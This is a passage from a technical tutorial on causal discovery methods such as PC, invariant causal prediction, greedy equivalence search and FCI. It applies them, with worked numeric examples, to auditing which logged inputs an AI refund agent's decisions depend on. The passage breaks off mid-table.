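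3. Look for variables A and C that are both connected to B but not to each other. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, draw A → B ← C.
4. Orient any remaining edge if the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new pattern of the kind in step 3.

In step 2, PC only has to hold variables fixed if they are still connected to one of the pair. If no arrow joins two variables, fixing the parents of one of them is enough to make the two independent, and PC keeps those parents among that variable's neighbours as long as the test results are correct. This saves many tests when each variable has few neighbours.

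In the refund example, PC runs six tests:

| Pair | Held fixed | χ² | 5% threshold | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, tone | Nothing | 1,280 | 3.84 | Stays |
| Tone, refund | Nothing | 1,620 | 3.84 | Stays |
| Damage, refund | Nothing | 1,037 | 3.84 | Stays |
| Damage, tone | Refund | 505 | 5.99 | Stays |
| Tone, refund | Damage | 1,211 | 5.99 | Stays |
| Damage, refund | Tone | 0 | 5.99 | Deleted |

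Step 3 uses the fact that two independent causes of a common effect become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose an agent grants refunds for damage and for late delivery, and damage is unrelated to lateness. Among refunded claims they become related, because a refunded parcel that arrived on time was probably damaged.

The refund logs show the opposite pattern. Damage and refund are dependent at first but become independent once tone is fixed, so tone is not their common effect. PC cannot orient either edge and returns damage — tone — refund, which represents the equivalence class of three graphs already described. Time order again leaves only damage → tone → refund, provided that the damage field records the state of the goods on arrival. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) compares the versions of PC in six software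 packages, all of which let the user enter this kind of knowledge in advance.

PC provably returns the correct equivalence class if every test result is correct, faithfulness holds and no common cause is hidden. (A variant called FCI allows for hidden common causes.) With real data, one wrong deletion changes which variables PC holds fixed in later tests, so the result can depend on the order in which the variables are listed. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes, measured in only 63 samples, and shuffled the order of the genes 25 times. Each run produced about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every run, but about 2,000 appeared in half of the runs or fewer. They propose updating the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests with a given number of fixed variables. This makes the set of edges independent of the order but requires more tests.

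### A simpler rule for the parents of an action

PC spends much of its effort on arrows between inputs, which the auditor of a single action doesn't need. If the data include every input and all the inputs come before the action, a simpler rule is enough:

*An input is a parent of the action exactly when the action depends on it given all the other inputs.*

The refund example takes two tests, both in the table above. The refund depends on tone given damage (χ² = 1,211) but not on damage given tone (χ² = 0), so tone is its only parent.

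*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) proves a version of this rule for factored decision processes, which describe each situation with separate variables. The paper uses the rule to learn how an agent's surroundings work, by finding which current variables and actions influence each variable at the next step. The same reasoning applies to a policy, with observations and memory as the inputs and the action as the output.

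This follows because outputs come last and do not influence each other, so every arrow into the action starts at an input. Any indirect route from damage to the refund must pass through another input, as in damage → tone → refund. Holding all the other inputs fixed blocks every such route, so any remaining dependence must come from a direct arrow from damage to the refund. Faithfulness guarantees that a direct arrow does produce a dependence.

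Pearl's theorem implies that the auditor does not need to assume faithfulness here if every combination of inputs occurs in the data. The rule then does little more than restate the definition of direct dependence. A lemma in *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) also shows that minimality is enough when the causal order is known.

Yu and colleagues assume that outputs don't influence each other, which matters if the auditor divides the action into parts. Suppose the agent decides on a refund and then writes a letter. The letter may well depend on the decision, so the auditor should include the decision among the inputs when looking for the letter's parents.

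### Adding experiments to the logs

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen's method, described in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016), lets an auditor use logs and experiments together. The auditor puts all the data in one table, adds a column that records which experiment each row came from, and runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on the result. The algorithm treats the new column, called a context variable, like any other variable. A randomised trial is the simplest case, with one context variable (the coin flip) and one outcome.

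Suppose the auditor submits 2,000 further claims, half of them with damaged goods, and arranges for 80% of the messages to be angry regardless of damage. The three graphs that PC could not tell apart now lead to different predictions. If a clerk fills in the damage field after reading the message, for example, the angrier messages will lead the clerk to tick "damaged" more often:

| Graph | Claims marked as damaged | Refund rate |
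|---|---|---|
| damage → tone → refund | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| damage ← tone → refund | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| damage ← tone ← refund | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.77 is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, and 0.74 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1.

If the first graph is the true one, PC can now find every arrow without knowing the time order. In both batches, half the claims concern damaged goods, so the context variable and damage are independent. They become dependent once tone is fixed, because damaged goods account for 90% of the angry messages in the logs and 50% in the experiment. This pattern shows that tone is a common effect of the two, so step 3 draws context → tone ← damage. The refund rates for angry and calm messages are the same in both batches, so the context variable and the refund are independent once tone is fixed and have no direct edge between them. Step 4 then draws tone → refund, because the reverse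 arrow would make tone a common effect of the context and the refund, and they would be dependent once tone is fixed.

The auditor doesn't have to tell the algorithm which variable the experiment changed. This is useful when the change was someone else's doing, such as a new complaint form that makes customers write more calmly. Mooij and colleagues require only that one structural causal model describes the system and its contexts together. They also offer three optional assumptions:

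- No variable in the system influences the context. An auditor who chose only angry claims for the experiment would violate this.
- No hidden variable influences both the context and the system.
- The context variables are all related to each other in a generic way, so the algorithm need not study the relations among them. This only makes sense if the other two assumptions hold.

The context column has to describe everything that differed between the batches. Mooij and colleagues give the example of plants that receive sugar dissolved in water while a control group receives nothing. If the experimenter records only the sugar, the sugar will appear to make plants grow. In an audit, the developer might have updated the agent between the logs and the experiment. The refund rate could then differ between batches even with every input fixed, and PC would keep an edge between the context and the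 refund. An edge like this is a good reason to check whether the agent changed or an input is missing from the list.

### Invariant causal prediction

Logs from different periods or shops can help even if nobody knows exactly what differed between them. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that the distribution of an effect given its causes stays the same in every context, unless someone intervenes on the effect itself. This idea suits a trained agent well because its policy stays the same from one shop to another unless someone retrains it.

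In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turn this into a method. They call each source of data an environment. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, they test whether the action's distribution given those inputs is the same in all environments. They then return the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

The refund agent has two inputs, so there are four sets of inputs to test. In the table below, the first environment is the logs. In the other two, the auditor has made a fixed share of messages angry regardless of damage, which breaks the link between damage and tone. Each pair of numbers gives the refund rate with and without damage, or for angry and calm messages.

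| Inputs held fixed | Logs | Link broken, 50% angry | Link broken, 80% angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Damage | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Tone | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Both | As for tone | As for tone | As for tone |

If the auditor compares the logs with the 50% environment, only the set containing damage alone fails. The empty set passes because the overall refund rate is 0.50 in both. The method returns only inputs that belong to every passing set, so it returns none, even though the experiment changed the input that the agent responds to.

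The 80% environment solves the problem. The refund rate rises to 0.77 there, so the empty set fails the invariance test, as does damage alone. Tone alone and tone with damage both pass, and the method returns tone because it is the only input in both sets.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) show in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* that if an input is a parent of the action and has been intervened on directly, every set that passes will include it, barring numerical coincidences. They conjecture that such coincidences have probability zero if the model's parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. I think auditors should take them more seriously, because people choose round numbers. In this example, the natural way to randomise tone is to flip a fair coin, which makes 50% of messages angry, exactly as in the logs.

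The method can also return nothing because the environments differ in the wrong way. Suppose a careless courier damages 80% of the goods and customers react as usual. The refund rate rises to 0.716, so the empty set fails. But the rate is still 0.86 with damage and 0.14 without, so damage alone passes. Tone alone and the two together also pass. No input is in all three sets, so the method returns nothing. The auditor can still conclude that the agent responds to damage, tone or both, because every set that passed contains at least one of them.

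If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every input the method returns is a true parent. The method returns only inputs that belong to every set that passed, so it can return a false parent only if the true set of parents is rejected. This is why the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, even though ten inputs give 1,024 sets to test.

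The guarantee requires that no intervention acted on the action itself, so it fails if the developer retrained the agent between environments. It doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues also show that an auditor with a single set of logs can split it into environments using any variable the action could not have influenced, such as the month of the claim.

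Merging similar environments gives each test more data but removes some of the differences the method relies on. With only one environment, the empty set always passes and the method returns nothing. Small samples have a similar effect. With 30 claims from each environment, a test would fail to distinguish refund rates of 0.50 and 0.77 about 40% of the time, and the auditor would then learn nothing about tone.

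### Sample size and the number of inputs

With a small sample, invariant causal prediction returns too few variables, and PC deletes edges that should stay. PC treats a failure to detect dependence as evidence of independence. This is dangerous in an audit because short logs alone can make an agent appear not to use an input it does use.

Suppose the refund agent grants 10% of claims from calm customers with damaged goods, instead of 5%. In 2,000 claims, we would expect 10 refunds from the 100 customers in this group, and χ² for damage given tone would be 4.33. This is below the threshold of 5.99, so PC would delete the edge between damage and refund, although damage doubles a calm customer's chance of a refund. With 8,000 claims, χ² would be about 17.3 and the edge would stay. An auditor who reports that an action does not depend on an input should also say how large a dependence the test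 could have detected.

The simpler rule for parents needs even more data, because it holds all the other inputs fixed at once. With ten yes-or-no inputs, each test divides the claims into 2⁹ = 512 groups, so 2,000 claims average about four per group. The 5% threshold rises from 5.99 to about 566, and the approximation used to set it becomes unreliable with groups this small.

One remedy is the grow-shrink algorithm, which Averin and colleagues describe among the alternatives to PC. It starts with an empty list and adds any input on which the action depends given the inputs already listed. It then removes any input that makes no difference given the others on the list. For the refund agent, it might add damage, then tone, and then remove damage. The algorithm normally finds a variable's parents, its effects and the other causes of those effects. If the data contain nothing later than the action,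 it finds only the parents. Each test holds fixed only the inputs on the current list, usually far fewer than all the inputs.

### Choosing a test

Another remedy is to replace the groups with a regression that predicts the action from all the inputs, then test whether leaving one out makes the prediction worse. This needs much less data, but the formula has to be roughly right. Suppose an agent refunds 95% of claims in which tone and damage disagree and 5% of the others. A logistic regression with one coefficient for tone and one for damage would estimate both as zero on the shop's logs, even though the agent uses both inputs. Adding a term for their combination would reveal the dependence. PC and grow-shrink would also miss the dependence, because they start with one input at a time and the refund rate is 14% for both angry and calm messages. The chi-squared test with the other input held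 fixed would detect it easily.

Inputs such as prices or delivery times are harder to hold fixed, because hardly any two claims have exactly the same value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the variable held fixed is continuous, any test that keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution will detect any given dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. A useful test therefore needs further assumptions. The result does not apply if the variable held fixed has only a few values, since the auditor can then test the claims at each value separately.

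Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. To test whether an action depends on price given delivery time, the auditor predicts the action and the price from delivery time, using any suitable regression method. The auditor then multiplies the two prediction errors for each claim and checks whether the average product differs from zero. The test is valid if both predictions are reasonably accurate, but it can miss a dependence that is positive in some cases and negative in others. For the agent that responds to disagreement between tone and damage, the average product is −0.081 for angry messages and +0.081 for calm ones, so the two cancel.

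Running many tests raises the risk of false alarms. With the simpler rule, an auditor with ten inputs runs ten tests and can use a threshold of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 for each. PC may run thousands, and its earlier results determine which tests it runs later. Averin and colleagues note that most software makes no correction and uses the significance level as an adjustable setting, where lower levels give fewer edges. They recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure for auditors who want explicit control, because it limits the expected share of false findings even when the tests are related. Invariant causal prediction needs a correction only if the auditor repeats it as new experiments come in. For that case, Gamella and Heinze-Deml divide the 5% level by the planned number of rounds.

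An auditor who can randomise an input avoids most of these difficulties. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence can be tested, even with continuous variables, if we know the distribution of one variable given those held fixed. An auditor who sets prices with a random number generator knows that distribution. They can draw new sets of prices from the same generator many times, leave the recorded actions unchanged, and calculate how strongly the actions are associated with each set. If the actions are more strongly associated with the real prices than with 95% of the redrawn sets, the auditor can conclude at the 5% level that the action depends on price, without assuming anything about the form of the agent's policy.

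## Finding the action's causes by scoring candidate graphs

A test-based search handles one pair of variables at a time. *Score-based discovery* instead gives each candidate graph a score that rises with its fit to the data and falls with its complexity, then searches for the graph with the highest score. If an auditor wants only the parents of one action, each candidate is a subset of the agent's inputs. The refund agent has four inputs.

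### Scoring the refund agent's possible parents

A common score is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, use it in this form:

BIC = ln L − (k/2) ln n

Here ln L is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the fitted model assigns to each recorded action. The model has k quantities to estimate, and the data has n rows.

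Suppose the auditor has 1,000 rows of the shop's logs. If tone is the only parent, the model estimates two refund rates, 0.95 and 0.05. The expected log-likelihood is

1,000 × (0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = −198.5

The penalty is (2/2) × ln 1,000 = 6.9, so the score is −205.4. The same calculation for all four candidates gives:

| Parents | Rates to estimate | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
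| Tone | 2 | −198.5 | 6.9 | −205.4 |
| Tone and damage | 4 | −198.5 | 13.8 | −212.3 |
| Damage | 2 | −405.0 | 6.9 | −411.9 |
| None | 1 | −693.1 | 3.5 | −696.6 |

The graphs in which the action has no parents or only damage as a parent both fit badly. Tone and damage together fit exactly as well as tone alone, so only the penalty excludes damage. An extra input can never make the fit worse, because the model can ignore it. In real logs, chance patterns would make the larger model fit slightly better, and in about one set of logs in 1,000 the improvement would exceed the extra penalty of 6.9. The BIC therefore works here like a test at a significance level of 0.001, and the level becomes stricter as the logs grow.

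This strictness makes weak dependences easier to miss. In an earlier variant of the agent, damage raised a calm customer's chance of a refund from 5% to 10%. A chi-squared test at the 5% level could detect this with 8,000 claims, but the BIC would typically leave damage out until the logs held about 10,200.

The penalty also depends on the form of the model. A table with a separate refund rate for every combination of eight yes-or-no parents has 256 rates, so its penalty with 1,000 rows is 884 points. The table would score below the model with no parents even if it predicted every action perfectly. A logistic regression with the same parents has nine coefficients and a penalty of only 31 points, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

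If tone and damage agree in every row, they predict the refund equally well and both score −205.4. Changing the penalty can't break the tie, because the two models are equally complex. If tone and damage disagreed in just 10 of the 1,000 claims, tone would lead by about 26 points.

### Greedy search over equivalence classes

If an agent has ten inputs, an auditor can score all 1,024 possible sets of parents for its action. Scoring every graph over all the variables soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, so most methods search only some of the graphs. The standard method is *greedy equivalence search* (GES). According to the review *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), GES assumes that the graph has no cycles, that faithfulness holds and that there are no hidden common causes.

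GES moves between equivalence classes, not individual graphs. It can do so because the BIC gives every graph in a class the same score, a property that *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) calls score equivalence. The search starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it removes edges in the same way. On 1,000 rows of refund logs it would proceed as follows:

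1. An edge between tone and refund would raise the score by 491, one between damage and tone by 365, and one between damage and refund by 285. GES adds the first.
2. It then adds the edge between damage and tone.
3. An edge between damage and refund would now lower the score by 6.9, so GES stops adding. No removal helps either.

The result is damage — tone — refund, the same class that the PC algorithm found. The two methods agree because each comparison of scores is in effect a conditional independence test. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) explains that, with enough data, adding an arrow raises the score exactly when the two variables are dependent given the parents already in the graph.

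With limited data, GES tends to add too many edges. After step 1, the graph can have either tone → refund or refund → tone, which are equivalent so far. Adding an arrow from damage to refund lowers the score by 6.9 if the graph has tone → refund, but raises it by 285 if the graph has refund → tone. GES doesn't add this unnecessary edge here because another edge scores better. In a four-variable example, Ejaz and Bareinboim found that an unnecessary edge of this kind scored highest in 31% of simulated datasets. Their algorithm, LGES, treats a drop in the score as evidence against a direct edge and stops considering that pair of variables for the current step. It ran up to ten times faster than GES.

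LGES also accepts suggestions about which edges exist, and it can delete a suggested edge if removing it later raises the score. This is useful in an audit because a developer usually has an account of how the agent decides, which may be wrong. If the shop's manual says that refunds depend on damage, LGES tries that edge first and adds it because it raises the score by 285. Once the two edges to tone are in place, removing the edge between damage and refund raises the score by 6.9, so LGES deletes it.

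Time order simplifies the search, and *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) adapts GES to use it. An auditor who knows that the action comes last can score its parents separately from the rest of the graph, but adding parents one at a time can still miss some. For the earlier agent that responds to disagreement between tone and damage, the empty parent set scores −408, either input alone scores −412, and both together score −212. A search that adds one input at a time would stop without adding either. With ten inputs, it is safer to score every set.

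### Rows in which the auditor set a variable

Hauser and Bühlmann's *greedy interventional equivalence search* (GIES) extends GES to experimental data. The log-likelihood has a term for each variable in each row. If the auditor sets the tone of a message, that row carries no information about what normally determines tone, so GIES drops the term for tone in that row and keeps the terms for damage and refund.

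Suppose the auditor adds 1,000 claims in which a fair coin decides the tone. On the original logs alone, the three graphs in the equivalence class tie at −1,234. With both batches, the terms are:

| Graph | Damage | Tone (logs only) | Refund | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| damage → tone → refund | −1,386 | −325 | −397 | 19 | −2,127 |
| damage ← tone → refund | −1,222 | −693 | −397 | 19 | −2,331 |
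| damage ← tone ← refund | −1,222 | −199 | −1,386 | 19 | −2,826 |

The second graph scores badly because it requires tone to determine damage by the same rule in the logs and the experiment. But 90% of angry messages in the logs concern damaged goods, compared with only 50% in the experiment.

Invariant causal prediction failed with a fair coin because the coin left the overall refund rate unchanged. GIES works with the coin because the auditor specifies which variable it determined. If the auditor instead pooled all 2,000 rows as ordinary logs, the three graphs would score equally again. Mislabelling experiments can cause worse problems than a tie. In Hauser and Bühlmann's simulations with four variables set at a time, GES, run on the experimental data as if they were ordinary logs, became less accurate as the sample grew.

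Even with perfect data, some graphs may remain indistinguishable. Provided that every variable goes unset in at least one batch, Hauser and Bühlmann prove that two graphs are indistinguishable exactly when they meet three conditions:

- They connect the same pairs of variables.
- They contain the same patterns A → B ← C in which A and C have no edge between them.
- For each experiment, deleting the arrows into the variables it set leaves the same pairs connected in both graphs.

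An experiment therefore reveals the direction of any edge between a variable it set and one it didn't. Setting tone reveals the directions of both edges in the refund graph. Setting both tone and damage in every experimental claim reveals tone → refund but leaves the edge between damage and tone undirected. An auditor who wants only the parents of the refund doesn't need that edge's direction.

GIES can get stuck on a wrong graph, however much data it has. *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (Wang, Solus and colleagues, 2017) constructs a seven-variable example in which the search can reach a wrong graph and then has an even chance of staying there. A procedure from Ejaz and Bareinboim avoids this by first finding the equivalence class from the logs. For each undirected edge, it then takes the experiments that set only one of its two variables and checks whether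 that variable helps predict the other. If it does, the procedure points the edge from the variable that was set to the other one. Experiments can no longer add a missing edge or remove an extra one, so the method is a poor choice when tone and damage almost always agree in the logs.

### Searching over orders

Wang and colleagues' own method, IGSP (interventional greedy sparsest permutation), searches for an order of the variables that produces a graph with the fewest arrows, and uses experiments to choose among ties. For each order it considers, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that come before the later one. Of the six orders of damage, tone and refund, the two that put tone last produce three arrows and the other four produce two.

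IGSP uses independence tests to determine each arrow, so the auditor can choose a test that suits the data and need not assume linear relationships. It still assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and a correct record of which variables were set in each experiment. Under these assumptions, it provably finds the right class with enough data, although GIES sometimes did better with small samples in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

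If the action comes last, IGSP draws arrows into it using the same rule for finding parents as in the previous section. So IGSP is worth running only if the auditor also wants to know how the inputs affect each other.

Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, extend IGSP to changes that nobody has documented. Their score adds the number of arrows to the number of variables whose distribution, given their parents, differs between the logs and each experiment. Lower is better. Suppose the shop introduces a new complaint form that makes the share of angry messages 80%, or 50%, regardless of damage, and the auditor doesn't know what the form affects:

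| Graph | Arrows | Changed at 80% | Score at 80% | Changed at 50% | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| damage → tone → refund | 2 | Tone | 3 | Tone | 3 |
| damage ← tone → refund | 2 | Tone, damage | 4 | Damage | 3 |
| damage ← tone ← refund | 2 | All three | 5 | Damage | 3 |

The true graph has the lowest score at 80%, but all three graphs tie at 50%, because the overall share of angry messages is then the same as in the logs. Squires and colleagues assume such cases don't occur, and use a two-variable example to show that no method can always find the right class without this assumption. Recording what each experiment changed removes the problem.

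### Scores that use neural networks

Inputs such as prices and delivery times may affect an action in ways that no simple formula captures. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) proposes DCDI, which uses neural networks to predict each variable from its possible parents. DCDI also gives each possible arrow a probability of being present. Training adjusts these probabilities and the networks together to maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty for each arrow.

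The numbers must also end up describing a graph without cycles. DCDI puts them in a matrix A, one row and one column per variable, and requires that

Tr(e^A) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The left side is zero only if there is no route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. For two variables with numbers a and b for the two opposite arrows, it equals 2 cosh(√(ab)) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

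The calculation takes time proportional to d³ at every training step, so doubling the number of variables makes it about eight times slower. Brouillard and colleagues nevertheless ran DCDI on graphs of 100 variables, and on datasets of a million rows. They prove that the graph with the best score is in the same equivalence class as the true graph if there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, an extended form of faithfulness holds, the networks are flexible enough and the data are unlimited. However, training may stop at a graph that doesn't have the best score.

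If the action comes last, no arrow can leave it, so an auditor who wants only its parents can drop the cycle condition. The auditor then trains a neural network to predict the action, with a penalty for each input it uses. To set the size of the penalty, Brouillard and colleagues choose the value that gives the best predictions on rows held back from training.

*SCOUT* (2026) and *RECLAIM* (2026) relax DCDI's assumptions. Both allow feedback loops. *SCOUT* can also be used without knowing what each experiment changed. *RECLAIM* also allows measurement errors, which are common in audits because a tone label usually comes from a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

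Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of the refund agent's messages at random. Among messages labelled angry, the refund rate is 94% for damaged goods and 50% for undamaged goods, because an "angry" label on a claim for undamaged goods is wrong half the time. With 1,000 rows, the label alone scores −412, and the label with damage scores −327. The BIC would therefore add damage as a parent by a wide margin, although the agent ignores damage. A test would make the same mistake. The auditor should check a sample of labels by hand before trusting the score or the test.

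Another approach trains a network on artificial datasets whose graphs are known, then uses it to predict the graph for a new dataset. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) reviews several such methods. They can avoid a long search, but an auditor would need evidence that the artificial datasets resemble an agent's logs.

### Probabilities for competing graphs

A search returns its best graph even when the second-best scores almost as well. Bayesian scoring instead gives each graph a probability. It multiplies the graph's prior probability by the probability of the data under that graph, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

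The mimic experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* applies this to two agents, blue and red, that step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other usually copies it. The researchers gave each agent a prior probability of 0.5 of being the leader. Watching the agents left that probability at 0.5 whatever they did, because "blue leads and red copies" and "red leads and blue copies" predict the same pairs of moves.

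The researchers then forced red to step left. As in GIES, the likelihood leaves out the forced step and includes only blue's response. Blue goes left half the time if it leads, but should usually follow red if red leads. The probability that blue leads therefore fell to 0.361 if blue also went left, and rose to 0.823 if blue went right.

These figures imply that the imitator matches the leader about 89% of the time:

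P(blue leads | blue goes left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36

P(blue leads | blue goes right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

A single matching step is weak evidence because even if blue were leading, it would often go left by chance. Repeating the test quickly strengthens the evidence. If blue matched red in nine of ten forced steps, the probability that blue leads would be about 0.025.

The BIC approximates the same calculation for the refund agent. If all candidate graphs are equally likely beforehand, the difference between two graphs' scores is roughly the natural logarithm of the odds between them. With 1,000 rows, the graph with tone as the only cause scores 6.9 points better than the graph with both tone and damage, so the odds in its favor are about e^6.9, or 1,000 to 1. With only 20 typical claims, the tone-only graph has a probability of about 94%, the graph with both causes 5%, and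 the damage-only graph 1.5%. If tone and damage agreed in every claim, the tone-only and damage-only graphs would be equally probable.

### Choosing between tests and scores

The methods differ most in what they report when there is little data. PC drops edges and invariant causal prediction returns fewer inputs, and the auditor can't tell from either output whether something is missing because the data support its absence or because there was too little data to detect it. A BIC search returns a single graph, so the auditor has to compare its score with the second-best graph's to see how close the two were. Bayesian probabilities show the uncertainty directly, which is useful when each run of the agent is expensive and the auditor must decide whether to pay for more.

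PC never restores an edge it deleted by mistake, and the missing edge can distort later tests. GES can remove an edge it added by mistake, but it may stop at a graph that no single change improves, even if a better graph exists. An auditor who knows the time order and scores every possible set of parents avoids both problems. The refund's part of the score is separate, so a mistake about how damage affects tone cannot change which parents the auditor selects for the refund.

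For a single action with about ten recorded inputs, scoring every set of inputs and reporting the probabilities is therefore a good default. Invariant causal prediction is better when the auditor needs a guaranteed limit on the chance of wrongly naming an input as a cause, for example when a regulator will act on the result, because BIC scoring doesn't provide one. GIES or LGES is a good choice when the auditor also needs the arrows among the inputs, and DCDI when those relationships are complicated and there is plenty of data.

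These probabilities don't cover graphs that the auditor left out, such as one with a hidden common cause. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses a score that can work despite such causes. The score ranks possible orderings of the variables by whether setting one variable noticeably shifts the distribution of another. Setting damage shifts the refund rate by 0.72, so the score would correctly place damage before the refund, but it wouldn't show that the agent ignores the damage field.

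## Hidden common causes and edits that change more than intended

Most of the methods described so far assume that the data include every variable that influences both an input and the action. An auditor can in principle meet this condition by recording everything that reaches the policy, but logs often omit part of it.

### Gaps in an agent's logs

Several kinds of information commonly go missing:

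- The log may omit the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a language model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They warn that updates to the system prompt confound this comparison.
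- An agent may retrieve text, such as a page of the shop's returns policy, while the log records only the search query.
- Notes from earlier conversations may influence both how the agent writes to a customer and what it decides.
- Several agents may read the same notice. Their decisions then rise and fall together, although none of them influences the others.
- The log may keep only some cases.

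Selective records can be misleading. Suppose the shop deletes every claim in which the goods were undamaged and the original refund agent refused to pay. Of the 1,000 claims for undamaged goods, only the 140 with refunds remain. Among calm customers, the refund rate in the remaining records is 5% for damaged goods and 100% for undamaged goods. Any test would find that refunds depend strongly on damage, even though this agent ignores it.

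Excluding cases because of what the agent received is less harmful than excluding them because of what it did. For example, Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments and those of business customers. This limits their estimates to the remaining kinds of conversation but, unlike deleting refusals, doesn't create a link between an input and the response.

### An account flag that nobody logged

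Suppose the shop flags the account of every customer who has lost a parcel before, and half of all accounts have the flag. Of the customers with a flag, 80% write angrily, compared with 20% of the others. A new version of the agent reads the flag and ignores the tone. It grants 95% of claims from flagged accounts and 5% of the rest. The log records the tone and the refund but not the flag:

P(refund | angry) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

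P(refund | calm) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

With 2,000 claims, χ² for tone and refund is 583, against a threshold of 3.84. With 1,000 claims, the BIC is 150 points better with tone as a parent of refund than with no parents. Both results support the wrong conclusion that refund depends on tone, and collecting more logs would make that conclusion look more certain.

If the auditor rewrites messages to be angry or calm, the result is different:

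| | Accounts with the flag | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote angrily | 80% | 0.77 |
| Customer wrote calmly | 20% | 0.23 |
| Auditor set the tone to angry | 50% | 0.50 |
| Auditor set the tone to calm | 50% | 0.50 |

When a coin flip sets the tone, the flag no longer influences it, so flagged accounts are equally common among angry and calm messages. This holds for any number of hidden flags, and the auditor does not need to know that they exist.

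Randomising tone removes the error for tone only. Suppose the agent also has access to the age of the account, which is stored in a live database that the auditor can't edit. If 70% of old accounts and 30% of new ones have the flag, the refund rates are 0.68 for old accounts and 0.32 for new ones, whether or not tone is randomised. The agent could be responding to age, to something correlated with it, or to both.

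The experiment also doesn't show what the agent responds to. A refund rate of 0.5 regardless of tone could mean that the agent decides at random. The auditor can check this by submitting each claim twice from the same account. If the agent decides at random, the two decisions will match half the time. If it reads the flag, they will match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and a rate that high suggests that an input is missing from the list.

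The auditor can get a similar warning from a second shop's logs. If only 30% of that shop's accounts have the flag, its refund rates are 0.62 for angry messages, 0.14 for calm ones and 0.32 overall. Invariant causal prediction would reject both tone alone and the empty set, the only candidates here. If the same agent runs in both shops, these rejections mean it uses something the auditor has not recorded.

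An agent's memory can be a hidden common cause too. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* tested two agents, one with a memory and one without, in a corridor where a floor tile shows which way to turn at the end. Both agents walked on the side that matched the tile in at least 98% of ordinary runs, so a log of positions and final turns would look almost the same for both and would suggest that position determines the turn. This was true only of the agent without a memory. The other agent's memory of the tile influenced both its position and its turn, so it still turned correctly after the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall.

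### The FCI algorithm

When an auditor can't set an input, the *FCI algorithm* (Fast Causal Inference) can sometimes detect a hidden common cause from the logs. Averin and colleagues explain that FCI keeps PC's assumptions of faithfulness and correct test results but allows for hidden causes and selective records. In outline:

1. Connect every pair of variables, then delete edges by testing for independence, as in PC.
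2. Look for common effects, also as in PC.
3. Run more tests and delete more edges. With hidden causes, the auditor may need to hold fixed variables that aren't connected to either member of a pair.
4. Look for common effects again in the remaining graph, then apply a longer list of rules to orient as many edges as possible.

Each end of an edge has one of three marks. According to *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018), an arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, even indirectly. A tail means that it does. A circle means that the data allow either. If the records are complete, the common edges read as follows:

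| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause |
| A ∘→ B | B does not cause A; A causes B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both |
| A ∘–∘ B | The data don't settle either direction |

If the records are selective, a tail at A can also mean that A influences which cases the log keeps.

An arrow A → B means less in FCI's output than in PC's. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* notes that A may influence B only through unrecorded variables, and that the two may also have a hidden common cause. The causes FCI finds for an action are therefore not necessarily its parents.

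To see how FCI can detect the hidden flag, suppose that damage also makes customers angrier. Half of the claims concern damaged goods, regardless of the flag, and customers write angrily with these probabilities:

| | Damaged goods | Undamaged goods |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged account | 0.95 | 0.65 |
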